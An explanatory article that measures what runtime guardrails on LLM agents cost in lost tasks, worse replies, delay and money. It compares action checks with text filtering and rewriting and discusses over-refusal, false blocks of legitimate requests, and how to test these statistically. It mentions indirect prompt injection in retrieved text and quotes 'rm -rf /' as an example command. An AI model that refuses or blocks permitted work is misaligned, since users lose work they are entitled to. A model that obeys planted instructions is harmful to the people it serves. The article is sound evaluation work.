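# What guardrails cost in useful work: checking an agent's actions compared with filtering or rewriting its text

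## Where a guardrail acts and what it can cost

In software that uses a large language model, a guardrail is a check that runs while the software is in use and is separate from the model's training. It can allow, warn about, block, change or reroute what the model reads, writes or does. Developers add guardrails because a trained model may still make mistakes, such as revealing a customer's address, obeying an instruction that a stranger hid in a web page, or sending money to the wrong person. A guardrail can be a few lines of ordinary code, such as a rule that no refund may exceed the price of the order, or a second language model that checks the first one's work.

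An agent is a language model with tools, which are functions in other software that let it look things up or change them. It can move money or delete files by mistake, which is a good reason to check its work early. But a check that misjudges a legitimate request also does damage, and anyone choosing a guardrail needs to know how much.

An online shop might have a support agent that can answer customers, read their records and issue refunds. A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked, gives the order number, 4417, and asks for her money back. The agent searches the shop's refund policy, looks up the order, calls the refund tool to return 40 euros, receives a confirmation from the payment system and replies to her.

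### Five points on the path of one request

The customer's message is the earliest thing a guardrail can check. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of a support agent with a helper model that reads each incoming message. If the message asks for maths homework help, the run ends before the main model starts. Developers can make the main model wait for the result or start both models at once, which saves time but wastes the main model's work whenever a message fails the check. If the guardrail wrongly stops a message at this point, none of the task gets done, so the kettle customer gets no lookup and no refund.

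A guardrail can next check the text that the agent fetches, such as the refund policy, the order record and perhaps the customer's earlier emails. Attackers can plant instructions in this text, which is called indirect prompt injection, so *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, includes retrieved results and stored memory among the inputs that a guardrail should validate. A check on retrieved text can also test relevance. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes a question-answering system that turns the question and each retrieved passage into vectors and averages the cosine similarity between them, which is higher when two texts are closer in meaning. The system rejects the question if the average is below 0.3. The check is meant to catch vague or off-topic questions, but it also rejects coherent questions when the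 search returns poor results. A similar check in the shop could deny a customer her refund because the shop's search engine failed to find the right text.

Then the agent proposes a tool call to refund 40 euros on order 4417. No money has moved yet. A check at this point can use the tool's name and risk class, the arguments, the customer's request and the agent's reasoning. The evaluator in *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) receives all of these. Ordinary text moderation works poorly here. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of `rm -rf /`, a command to delete everything on a machine. The verdict of Llama Guard, a text classifier, will depend on the words around the command, although the action is irreversible regardless of them. For the same reason, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace what agents do, calls for checks on tool arguments, execution state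 and downstream effects as well as text.

Ordinary code can do part of that job. The checks in *Look Before You Leap* (2026) are deterministic, so the same action in the same environment always gets the same verdict. They test whether an action is valid and unambiguous, but not whether it is the right thing to do. Such a check would catch a refund for an order number that does not exist, but it would pass a well-formed refund to a customer the shop owes nothing.

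After the payment system runs the refund, it sends a response to the agent, and a guardrail can check that response too, for card numbers or planted instructions. Blocking the response can't stop the refund, because the 40 euros have already been sent. If the guardrail withholds the confirmation, the agent may tell the customer that the refund failed, or may try to issue it a second time.

The last point where a guardrail can act is the reply, which it can search for leaked personal data, abuse, or promises that the shop does not make. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, output checks take more time and computing than input checks because they must wait for the model's output and then process more data.

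Products divide this path differently. Microsoft lists four intervention points for agents on its Foundry platform: user input, tool call, tool response and output. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Oracle for applications with one or many agents, adds the registration of new tools and the messages and handoffs between agents.

### What the guardrail checks, what it does next, and who runs it

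Descriptions of guardrails often run three facts together, and the costs make little sense until they come apart.

A content-level guardrail judges or changes the text of prompts, retrieved material or replies. An agent-level guardrail, or action check, judges a proposed tool call before it runs. Where a guardrail runs does not determine which kind it is. Microsoft's classifiers for hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence can run at the tool-call point, where they scan the words an agent is about to send to a shop's refund tool, but they do not detect whether the shop owes anyone a refund.

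The label "agent-level" also doesn't establish where a guardrail acts, because sources use it differently. In *Guardrails*, documentation from the automation vendor UiPath, the "agent level" covers the agent's own prompts or system instructions, and tools have a separate level. UiPath's *Out-of-the-box guardrails* describes the agent scope as the agent's input and output prompts. OpenAI also uses "agent-level" for input and output guardrails, and warns developers not to rely on those alone when every tool call needs a check. Verma and colleagues, however, use the phrase for checks on tool calls. A buyer who reads in their paper that agent-level guardrails don't reduce useful work, and then selects "Agent" in UiPath's settings, will get a text filter instead of the tool-call checks described in the paper.

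The response to a failed check is a separate choice. The mildest is to log the event or attach a warning and let the run continue. Not every product offers this for agents. In Foundry, a developer can choose to annotate flagged text without blocking it for a plain model, but the only option for agents is to annotate and block. A block can end the run or come with feedback. OpenAI's tool guardrails support both, since they can halt the run or reject the call with a message. Suppose the agent mistypes the order number as 4471. If the guardrail halts the run, the customer gets nothing. If it returns the message that order 4471 belongs to someone else, the agent can correct the number and continue, having wasted one step. *Look Before You Leap* makes the same point about false alarms: when the agent can retry or repair a refused action, a wrong refusal wastes a step but leaves no corrupted state.

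Some systems involve a person in the decision. Kachuee and colleagues use four decisions: allow, reflect (give feedback without blocking), confirm with the user, and block. When guardrails disagree, the most restrictive decision applies. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) argues for three decisions (execute, ask and refuse), on the ground that a system limited to yes-or-no verdicts can handle an unclear case only by escalating it to the user. In a shop, for example, an agent should probably ask before refunding a customer's third cracked kettle in a month, but it should refuse to send a refund to a stranger's account.

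A guardrail can also alter the text. Redaction removes a piece, such as a card number. Rewriting replaces the whole reply, commonly in one of two ways. In self-repair, the model that wrote the failing reply revises it using the evaluator's feedback. In server-side rewriting, the guardrail service runs a separate model that writes the replacement. These methods work poorly on actions. Redacted text can still be read, but a refund call with the account number blanked out becomes a different call or a broken one. Warlock.js, a JavaScript toolkit, converts any "redact" verdict on a tool's arguments into a block, because silently changed arguments would have unpredictable side effects. The last option is fallback, in which the system answers a flagged request with a less capable model.

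The third fact is who acts. The deployer, here the shop, may write its own checks. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails* describes a Python tool that runs whatever function the developer supplies. The deployer may instead send the material to an outside service. UiPath passes detection of personal data to a Microsoft service and detection of prompt injection to Noma Security, whose servers are in the United States. The model's provider may also intervene, even if the shop has no guardrail of its own. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that most closed models served over the internet come with built-in mechanisms such as input and output filters or prompt rewriting. The deployer may have little control over these mechanisms, and they can be blunt. In Verma and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 returned empty or malformed replies to customer-support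 prompts, which the researchers attributed to the provider's content filtering.

### Counting the errors

To define the terms with invented counts, suppose that over some months the support agent proposes 1,050 refunds, and an action check judges each call. The shop owes 1,000 of these refunds. A fraudster or a planted instruction prompted the other 50, which the shop does not owe.

| Proposed refund calls | Check allows | Check blocks | Total |
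|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Harmful | 10 | 40 | 50 |

The 20 legitimate calls that the check blocked are false positives, or false alarms. The false-positive rate is their share of all legitimate calls, 20 in 1,000 or 2%. The 10 harmful calls that got through are false negatives, and the false-negative rate is 10 in 50, or 20%. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, write these rates as the conditional probabilities P(reject | safe) and P(accept | harmful). Neither rate can be interpreted without knowing what is being counted, because wrongly blocking 2% of calls, 2% of tasks or 2% of customer sessions disrupts different amounts of work.

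The task completion rate is the share of legitimate tasks that the guarded system finishes, and it can't be calculated from the false-positive rate alone. If the agent gets 12 of the 20 blocked refunds through by another route, such as asking the customer for a photo of the kettle, those 12 are recoveries. The false alarms then prevented at most 8 completions per 1,000 tasks, and possibly fewer, because the agent might have failed some of those 8 anyway.

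A guardrail's false-positive rate can differ greatly from its effect on how many tasks an agent completes. *GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran agents through 580 scenarios with tools. The largest group, with 118 scenarios, was customer service. The guardrail checks each proposed call for bad arguments, skipped tools and pointless calls. If it finds a problem, it sends the agent feedback for up to two rounds, then blocks the call permanently and alerts a person. Without the guardrail, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 passed 429 scenarios and failed 151. With it, 2 of the 429 failed, which the paper reports as a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and 30 of the 151 passed. Completion therefore rose from 429 scenarios to 457, or from 74% to 79%.

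Those figures count whole scenarios, so they leave out false alarms where the guardrail wrongly rejected a call but the agent got it through on a second try. The agent ran at default settings, so two runs of the same scenario can differ by chance. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, served as the guardrail, helped generate the scenarios and graded the results, which may make the recoveries look better than they were. The direction is still plausible, because this guardrail targets clumsy mistakes more than attacks, and an agent can do better if it is told about its mistakes in time.

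A task can count as complete even when a guardrail has made the answer worse. Suppose the customer gets her refund, but a guardrail has replaced the agent's reply with a vague paragraph that leaves out the amount and the date. A utility score is meant to capture this loss by grading how useful a reply is, usually with another language model as the grader. Verma and colleagues have a model rate each reply from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, specificity, actionability, completeness and tone, then average the ratings. In the notation of Kuamr and colleagues, the loss is E[U(y) − U(y′)], the average drop in score from the original output y to the guarded output y′. Kachuee and colleagues use "utility" differently, to mean success on benign tasks, which is closer to completion.

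### What a guardrail can cost

These measures were designed to capture lost tasks and worse answers, but guardrails also cause delay. Kumar and colleagues report that checks by a language model are typically 5 to 10 times slower than checks by a small classifier, and an agent may have to wait for several checks in one conversation. Naik and colleagues run three model-based checks before every step that uses a tool. If the kettle request takes three such steps (policy search, order lookup, refund), the checks add nine model calls before the customer gets a reply, although the three checks in each step run in parallel.

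Each of those calls also costs money. Kachuee and colleagues limit this cost by skipping checks that are irrelevant to an event. The deterministic checks in *Look Before You Leap* avoid it because they use no model.

Interruptions are harder to see in a results table. OpenAI's developer kit can pause a run before a sensitive call, store its state and resume it once a person has approved. A shop that required approval for every refund might record no false blocks and a perfect completion rate, while paying someone to approve each refund and making customers wait. A broken guardrail can also interrupt work, or it can stop checking while the run continues. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to fail closed, so the action does not run if the review times out. Warlock.js fails open: when a detector crashes, it records the fault and lets the run continue. If the shop's guardrail went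 down, failing closed would stop refunds, and failing open would let them through without that check.

Kumar and colleagues argue that any attempt to let less harm through must lose some utility or usability. But they make this claim about filters on a model's text output, and an agent that can retry a blocked call is in a different position. Verma and colleagues report results that seem to fit this difference. Checks on tool calls had no measurable effect on task completion, while server-side rewriting reduced the utility score by 22.3%. However, the guardrail that inspected actions blocked them, while the one that inspected text rewrote it, so the comparison doesn't show whether the cost depends on what a guardrail checks or on what happens after a check fails.

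## Measuring the loss: tasks, scores and sample size

Another weakness of the comparison by Verma and colleagues is that they scored rewritten replies for usefulness but counted completed tasks for action checks. Rewriting may therefore not have reduced the number of completed tasks, and action checks may have made replies less useful without anyone measuring it. A fair comparison tests both guardrails on the same tasks and records both reply usefulness and task completion.

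The shop could run such a test on its own support agent. It would first collect legitimate tasks, plan to run each one once with the guardrail and once without, choose the outcome to measure and set the largest loss it would accept. Then it would run the tasks, compute an interval for the loss and read the runs that failed. It has to choose the outcome and the acceptable loss before the runs, because once it has seen the results it can usually find some outcome that looks fine.

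### Legitimate tasks that look suspicious

Most requests to a shop look innocent, so the test also needs legitimate tasks that resemble misuse. For example, one customer wants her refund on a new card because her bank cancelled the old one. Another pastes in a phishing email and asks whether the shop sent it, so his message contains the kind of instruction that an injection filter looks for. Kuamr and colleagues call such cases pseudo-harm and take theirs from fields like healthcare and law. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures over-refusal with XSTest, which matches each safe prompt with an unsafe one of similar structure. These pairs expose a guardrail that reacts to wording alone.

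People should decide which tasks are legitimate before the guardrail runs, because models can get this wrong for the same reasons that guardrails do. *OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for over-refusal, gives the example of a question about which stock-trading methods are illegal, which a model may label toxic because of the word "illegal". Accepting that label would mean counting a false alarm on the question as a correct block. If a model has to do the labelling, the guardrail's verdict should at least be hidden from it. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes this precaution for samples from production. The framework also keeps near-duplicate conversations in the same data split, so that developers don't tune a guardrail on one copy and test it on another.

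The shop should report ordinary and borderline tasks separately. Suppose a guardrail wrongly stops 1% of ordinary tasks and 20% of borderline ones. A test set with equal numbers of each gives a combined false-positive rate of 10.5%. If only 5% of the shop's real tasks are borderline, the rate in use is just under 2%.

The guarded and unguarded runs of a task must start from the same state, with the same agent and the same tools. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) advises shuffling the order of runs. If all the unguarded tasks ran on Monday and all the guarded ones on Tuesday, the effect of a model update on Monday night could be mistaken for an effect of the guardrail.

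### What each outcome can hide

The main outcome should match the damage that the guardrail could do. An action check on refunds could leave a task unfinished, so the shop can check the payment record to see whether 40 euros was refunded on order 4417 exactly once. For a guardrail that rewrites replies, the utility score matters more. The shop should still record the other measures, since each misses something.

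| Outcome | What it measures | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion rate | Legitimate tasks finished | Worse replies; any loss at all if the agent rarely finishes |
| Utility score | Graded quality of replies | Whether the action happened; the grader's own bias |
| False-positive rate | Legitimate items stopped | Recoveries; tasks that went wrong without a block |
| Latency ratio | Guarded run time divided by unguarded run time | Blocked tasks, which end early and look fast |
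| Cost per task | Spending divided by tasks | Blocked tasks, which look cheap |

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured several of these together on 300 safe household tasks for a simulated robot. One guardrail, RoboSafe, checks every movement and can make the robot revise its plan. It intercepted 91% of the safe tasks, yet the robot completed 11.3%, more than the 9% that RoboSafe left alone. The robot must therefore have completed at least a few tasks after an interception, which the false-positive rate can't show.

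Wang and colleagues measured a latency ratio of 0.96 for EMBGuard, a classifier that can read the instruction before the robot starts planning, which means that tasks took less time on average with the check than without it. This is because the average includes blocked tasks, and a task that ends at the first check takes almost no time. They therefore also timed the guardrails alone. AgentSpec, which uses plain rules, added almost no time, while RoboSafe added the most, at 22.8 seconds per task.

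Cost per attempted task has the same flaw, which the shop can fix by dividing by completed tasks instead. Suppose 1,000 unguarded tasks cost 100 euros and the agent completes 705. A guardrail ends blocked runs early, so the same 1,000 tasks cost 95 euros, but the agent completes only 600. The cost per attempted task falls from 10 cents to 9.5, while the cost per completed task rises from 14.2 cents to 15.8.

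### When the agent fails anyway

A loss can go undetected in completion rates if the unguarded agent hardly ever succeeds. *MirrorGuard* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had this problem with computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. It used 39 benign tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of computer work that allows 15 steps per task. One of the agents tested, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, completes only about 4.4% of OSWorld tasks without a guardrail, which would be fewer than two of the 39. A guardrail that blocked every task would lower that rate by about 4.4 points, so a buyer willing to accept losses of up to 5 points would approve it.

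Zhang and colleagues switched to the false refusal rate, the share of benign tasks that a guardrail blocks or refuses, and found large differences. On average across six agents, GuardAgent, which ends the run when it detects a violation, refused 22.2% of the tasks. Think Twice, a correction model trained on text-only tools, refused 62.4%. MirrorGuard, the team's own system, which rewrites the agent's reasoning before the agent acts, refused 5.1%.

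The switch made sense, but the refusal rate misses some failed tasks. MirrorGuard often makes the agent verify something before it continues. If that extra check uses up the last of the 15 steps, the task fails but isn't counted as a refusal. A guardrail can also have a low refusal rate because it fails to detect risks. In the same comparison, a large general-purpose model whose corrections were guided only by a prompt refused 8.1% of benign tasks, but the agents it guarded still behaved unsafely in about half of the risky tasks in a benchmark called RiOSWorld. The sample of 39 tasks is also too small to give a precise rate. Two refusals in 39 tasks make 5.1%, with a 95% interval from under 1% to about 17%.

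If a team has enough tasks that the agent can usually finish, it is better to test on those. The team should select them using earlier runs, separate from the ones it compares. If it keeps the tasks that the agent completed once and uses those same runs as the unguarded baseline, the guarded runs will look worse whatever the guardrail does, because some of the baseline successes were luck.

### When a language model gives the grade

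Verma and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to score utility, and it was also one of the four models whose replies it graded. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews the known biases of such judges, whose scores can depend on the order of two replies, their length, and whether the judge or a related model wrote them. Order doesn't matter here because GPT-5.2 graded one reply at a time, but the preference for related models also occurs in that kind of scoring. If GPT-5.2 has this preference, it would give higher scores to replies it had repaired than to equally useful ones rewritten by the guardrail's separate model, and server-side rewriting would appear to reduce utility more than it does.

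It is unclear how much LLM judges' preference for their own text matters. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports raw scores from ten recent judges. GPT-5.5 gave its own texts 0.86 points more on average than it gave other models' texts, and Grok 4.3 gave its own 0.67 points less. The apparent self-preference disappeared after controlling for confounding factors. A model may score its own answers higher because they are better, or because it cannot recognise a bad answer to a hard question. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a baseline for the second problem. It compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a similarly wrong answer from another model of comparable ability, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

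Two of the ten judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. A judge that uses so little of its scale may be worse for measuring the loss from a guardrail, because its scores would show little loss for almost any guardrail.

Judges are much more reliable at identifying refusals than at rating the quality of a reply. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), three judges agreed almost perfectly about refusals, with a kappa of 0.98 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They agreed only coarsely about quality, and the researchers dropped that score. Judges in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) agreed with a human annotator about refusals, with a kappa above 0.89 on 1,540 samples. But when *PsychoSafe* (2026)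 compared a judge with two human raters on 50 replies, the judge's scores for psychological grounding were 0.56 points higher than one rater's and 0.94 higher than the other's. A shop that used such a judge to grade polite refusals could record them as decent service.

Even a count of refusals can be biased by the choice of judge. Two judges in *PowerBench* (2026) disagreed on 151 of 2,880 replies (5.2%). In 133 of those, the same judge was the one that labeled the reply a refusal, so switching judges would shift the refusal rate by 4 percentage points. Errors that affect guarded and unguarded replies equally cancel out in the difference between their refusal rates. But the errors may not be equal if the guardrail changes how replies sound, for example by adding warnings that the judge mistakes for refusals. *PowerBench* tells its judge to "judge completion, not tone", and a guardrail test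 should use the same instruction.

The shop should be most careful about using a model to judge which blocks were justified. In *SARSteer* (2025), people and a model judge labelled the same 500 replies. The judge labelled 43 of 314 safe replies unsafe and only 3 of 186 unsafe replies safe. At that rate, about one false alarm in seven would pass as a correct block. Judges can also miss harmful replies. One in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) accepted step-by-step advice on a deepfake advertising campaign because the reply included a section on ethics. Using two judges from different model families helps somewhat. Having people grade a sample of replies from both arms, without knowing which passed through the guardrail, helps more.

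### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Wang and colleagues' robot completed 64.8% of the safe tasks without a guardrail and 63.8% with AgentSpec. The gap is about three tasks in 300 and wouldn't be statistically significant on any ordinary test. If we treat the two sets of runs as independent samples, the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of about 9 percentage points to a gain of about 7. This test is too small to distinguish a guardrail that loses none of the robot's useful work from one that loses an eighth of it.

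An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no difference, and a small study often can't reject that assumption even when the difference is large. For claims of the form "as good as before, but safer", Krishnamachari recommends a non-inferiority test, which assumes that the loss from the guardrail is at least some margin d. The shop can reject this assumption if the upper end of the 95% interval for the loss is below d.

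*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) applies this rule to the accuracy of decision models, with a margin of 2 points. The rule amounts to a one-sided test at the 2.5% level. The paper treats an interval that contains zero but is too wide to meet the margin as "no difference detected", not as equivalence. A loss can also be both real and acceptable. For example, an interval from 0.3 to 1.6 points shows that the guardrail lowers the score, but by less than 2 points.

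The margin depends on how much loss is acceptable, which statistics can't determine. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites a clinical trial of antibiotic doses for children with pneumonia that accepted a margin of 8 points. A shop with 1,000 refund requests a month could base its margin on how many extra cases its staff can handle by hand. If they can handle 20, the margin is 2 points. The shop has to set the margin before the test. *PRISM* (2026) uses a margin of 7 points that a reviewer suggested after the results were in, and rightly labels that analysis exploratory. If the shop didn't set a margin in time, it can follow *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) and report the tightest margin that the data support, which is about 9 points for AgentSpec.

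### How many tasks the test needs

The number of runs needed in each arm is approximately

n = (z_a + z_b)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the completion rate expected in both arms and d is the margin. From the normal curve, z_a is 1.96 for a one-sided 2.5% test and z_b is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning that a guardrail that does not lower the true completion rate has an 80% chance of passing. With p at 70.5%, close to the rates that Verma and colleagues report, and a margin of 2 points, the calculation is 7.85 × 0.416 / 0.0004, or about 8,200 runs per arm, compared with the 1,600 they ran.

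Pairing greatly reduces the number of runs the test needs. The term 2p(1 − p), here 41.6%, is the share of tasks that would change outcome between arms if the two runs of a task were independent. But the runs are strongly correlated, because an easy refund tends to succeed both times. If only 10% of tasks change outcome, in either direction, 0.10 replaces 0.416 in the formula and the shop needs about 2,000 tasks, each run once per arm.

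| Margin | Unpaired, runs per arm | Paired, 10% of tasks change | Paired, 20% of tasks change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 32,600 | 7,800 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 8,200 | 2,000 | 3,900 |
| 5 points | 1,300 | 310 | 630 |

The saving requires no new runs if the data already exist. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) compares averages from three whole runs, but acknowledges that a paired test on its 5,000 individual items would be stronger and would need no additional model calls. McNemar's test, the usual one for paired yes-or-no outcomes, uses only the tasks whose outcomes changed.

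The 10% is an assumption, which the shop can check by running the unguarded agent twice on a few hundred tasks and counting the tasks whose results change. The formula also assumes that the guardrail causes no loss. If it causes a 1-point loss, only 1 point is left between the true loss and a 2-point margin, and the test needs about four times as many tasks.

If a guardrail only blocks, and rarely does, the shop can put an upper limit on the loss in completion without any unguarded runs. Unless the delay makes a task time out, such a guardrail can't affect a task it never interrupts, so the loss can't be larger than the share of legitimate tasks it interrupts. If it interrupts 8 of 1,000, the 95% interval for that share ends at about 1.6%, and the shop can rule out a 2-point loss.

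Repeated runs of the same task tend to give similar results, so running 400 tasks five times each gives fewer than 2,000 independent results. If the refund tool fails on foreign addresses, for example, all five runs of a task with a foreign address will probably fail. Treating such runs as independent is a mistake Krishnamachari calls pseudoreplication. With m runs per task and a correlation r between the results of those runs (in a paired test, between the differences), the effective sample size is the total number of runs divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. At r = 0.5, the 2,000 runs are equivalent to about 670 independent ones, and no number of repeats could raise that above 800. Verma and colleagues' 1,600 runs per arm come from 400 scenarios on four models, so they need the same correction, though nobody has published the correlation. The simple remedy is to average the runs of each task into one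 number and compute the interval over tasks.

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, show how easily a small task set can mislead. They ran three workflows twice on each of 80 tasks from τ-bench, which tests agents with tools and simulated users. On the first 40 tasks, a workflow that added planning and a model-based check beat the plain agent by 3.75 points, or three more successful runs out of 80. On the other 40 tasks, the gain was zero. Every workflow failed many of the same tasks, so those tasks could not help compare the workflows, a milder form of the problem seen with MirrorGuard.

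### Empty replies and the tasks that changed

Leaving out blocked or empty replies because they have no text to grade can make a loss in completed tasks look like a gain. For example, an unguarded agent might complete 705 of 1,000 tasks, or 70.5%. With the guardrail, 100 tasks end in an empty reply, and the agent completes 660 of the other 900. The completion rate is 66% if the empty replies count as failures, a loss of 4.5 points, but 73.3% if they are left out, an apparent gain of 2.8 points. Utility scores have the same problem unless a blocked reply gets the lowest grade.

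Some studies have good reason to exclude these cases. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) removes refusals because it studies how models edit text, and a refusal contains no edit. That reason doesn't apply to a study of usefulness. Verma and colleagues excluded 524 outputs, many of them empty or malformed, which is a reason to read their content results with care. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025), a benchmark for voice assistants, counts an empty reply as a refusal, which is the right rule for a guardrail test.

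After that, someone has to read the tasks whose outcome changed. Say there were 200 of these among the shop's 2,000 tasks, and the agent finished 120 of them only without the guardrail and 80 only with it, a net loss of 2 points. If the log records that the guardrail intervened in only 30 of the 120, the other 90 failed by chance, much as the 80 did without the guardrail, and blocking lowered the completion rate by at most 1.5 points. The shop can also use those 30 runs to find what to repair. If most of them are refunds to a replacement card, it can change one rule. If the agent gave up after a block that it could have worked around, the block message needs rewriting.

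## Checking actions before they run: when tasks survive and when they are lost

The claim that checking actions doesn't reduce useful work comes from an experiment by Verma and colleagues. They wrote 400 scenarios in which an agent has to decide on a tool call, 80 each in financial transactions, healthcare data, email, files and databases, and system administration. Three annotators agreed on which scenarios were safe. Four models then attempted every scenario under four conditions, for 1,600 runs per condition and 6,400 in all.

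Without a guardrail, the agent's calls ran unchecked. The text-only check decided whether a call could run by judging what the agent wrote, while the pre-action check judged the call itself. In the last condition, the agent also received feedback on a blocked call and could revise its plan.

| Condition | Unsafe executions | Legitimate tasks completed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 10.6% | 70.2% | none |
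| Text-only check | 8.1% | 71.0% | 2.0% |
| Pre-action check | 7.7% | 70.8% | 2.2% |
| Pre-action check with plan revision | 7.1% | 71.3% | 1.7% |

The paper's headline figure, a 33% cut in unsafe executions, is in the last row. The check alone cut them by 27%, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.614). The agents revised their plans only 31 times, which is too few to show whether feedback saves legitimate tasks.

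The text-only check is a content-level guardrail, but here it blocked calls instead of rewriting replies. It lost no more completions than the action check, and its false-positive rate was about the same. This comparison is fairer than the paper's headline contrast because both guardrails block the call when a check fails. It suggests that the 22.3% drop in usefulness in the team's other experiment probably came from rewriting text rather than inspecting it.

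### Could the experiment have detected a loss?

Verma and colleagues write that agent-level guardrails have "no measurable task completion cost". This is reassuring only to the extent that they could have detected a small drop in completion. If all 1,600 runs per condition count towards completion and are independent, the 95% interval for the change extends about 3 percentage points either side of the observed value.

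The loss from false positives would be smaller than that. The unguarded agent finished 70.2% of the tasks, so a false-positive rate of 2.2% would lower the completion rate by about 1.5 percentage points if the agent never recovered from a block. Even if the agent would otherwise have finished every blocked task, the loss would be 2.2 points. The experiment could not have distinguished either figure from zero.

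The completion figures probably rest on far fewer than 1,600 runs. The paper gives no denominator for them, but its safety figures suggest 250 runs per model in each condition, not 400. One model's unsafe rate is 9.6%, which is exactly 24 out of 250 but matches no count out of 400 (38 gives 9.5% and 39 gives 9.75%). A base of 250 fits the unsafe rates of all four models in all four conditions. The published p-value of 0.007 for the drop from 10.6% to 7.1% is also close to what 1,000 runs per condition would give, while 1,600 would give a value below 0.001.

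Probably 250 of the 400 scenarios were harmful and 150 were legitimate, which would leave 600 runs per condition for measuring completion. The published completion and false-positive rates are all consistent with 600 runs too. With that many runs, the interval widens to about 5 points on either side, so a true loss of 4 points would fit the data.

The false alarms are better evidence than the completion rates, because a check that only blocks can't lose more tasks than it wrongly interrupts. A rate of 2.2% in 600 runs is 13 interruptions. The 95% interval for that rate ends at about 3.7%, so the loss in completion should be smaller than that. This assumes that the false-positive rate counts runs, and it ignores that four models attempted each scenario, which makes the true interval somewhat wider. The evidence is strong enough for a buyer who could accept a 5-point loss, but not for the shop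 with its 2-point margin.

The paper is also inconsistent about task completion, giving 34–38% in a figure caption and 70–71% in the text without reconciling them. If the caption is right, the agents failed most of the legitimate tasks anyway, and a false-positive rate of 2.2% could be expected to lower completion by only about 0.8 percentage points. The researchers work for Responsible AI Labs, which built the guardrail. They have published the scenarios and scores, so an outsider could determine both the denominator and the completion rate.

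A simpler reason so little useful work was lost is that the check rarely stepped in. For every 106 unsafe executions without a guardrail, 77 still occurred with the pre-action check. A guardrail that prevents only about a quarter of unsafe actions can also let most safe ones through. These figures don't show how much useful work a stricter check would prevent.

### When a block ends the task

Some of the guardrails that Wang and colleagues tested on household robots were much stricter, and their cost was plain. It was also predictable. Suppose the unguarded agent completes a share c of legitimate tasks and the guardrail wrongly stops a share f. If a block ends the task, and if the stopped tasks would have succeeded as often as the rest, then

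guarded completion = c × (1 − f)

The robot completed 61.87% of the safe tasks without a guardrail when the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 planned its movements. EMBGuard, which read the robot's whole plan before it moved, wrongly stopped 26.76% of the safe tasks. The formula therefore predicts a completion rate of 61.87% × 0.7324, or 45.3%, with the guardrail, close to the actual rate of 45.15%.

The same calculation works for other guardrails in the benchmark. With GPT-4o as the planner, c is 64.77%.

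| Planner | Guardrail and what it reads | False-positive rate | Predicted completion | Observed completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | EMBGuard, plan | 26.8% | 45.3% | 45.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | EMBGuard, plan and camera image | 18.1% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Llama Guard, instruction | 2.7% | 60.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o | EMBGuard, plan | 31.1% | 44.6% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o | Llama Guard, plan | 21.7% | 50.7% | 53.0% |
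| GPT-4o | AgentSpec, each movement | 3.4% | 62.6% | 63.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | RoboSafe, each movement | 74.9% | 15.5% | 20.7% |
| GPT-4o | RoboSafe, each movement | 91.0% | 5.8% | 11.3% |

The predictions are within 2.5 points of the actual results, except for RoboSafe. Misses of that size could be due to chance, or a guardrail may have stopped tasks that the robot tended to fail anyway, in which case the formula overstates the loss.

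RoboSafe did better than predicted because it allows replanning, and the gap roughly measures how much that helped. With GPT-4o, RoboSafe interrupted tasks that should have yielded 58.9 points of completion, and the robot recovered 5.5 of those points. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it recovered 5.2 of 46.4. Replanning therefore saved only about one in ten of the interrupted tasks that the robot would otherwise have finished, so a guardrail that allows replanning can still lose much of the useful work if it interrupts most of it.

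The benchmark results also cast doubt on the idea that checking actions is what keeps a guardrail from disrupting useful work. Llama Guard and EMBGuard can read either the user's instruction or the finished plan, which is closer to a proposed action. Both raised more false alarms when they read the plan. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner, Llama Guard's false-positive rate was 2.7% on instructions and 18.4% on plans, and EMBGuard's was 18.1% and 26.8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the verbs in a detailed plan look riskier out of context. For example, an instruction to make a salad sounds harmless, but the plan for it includes picking up a knife.

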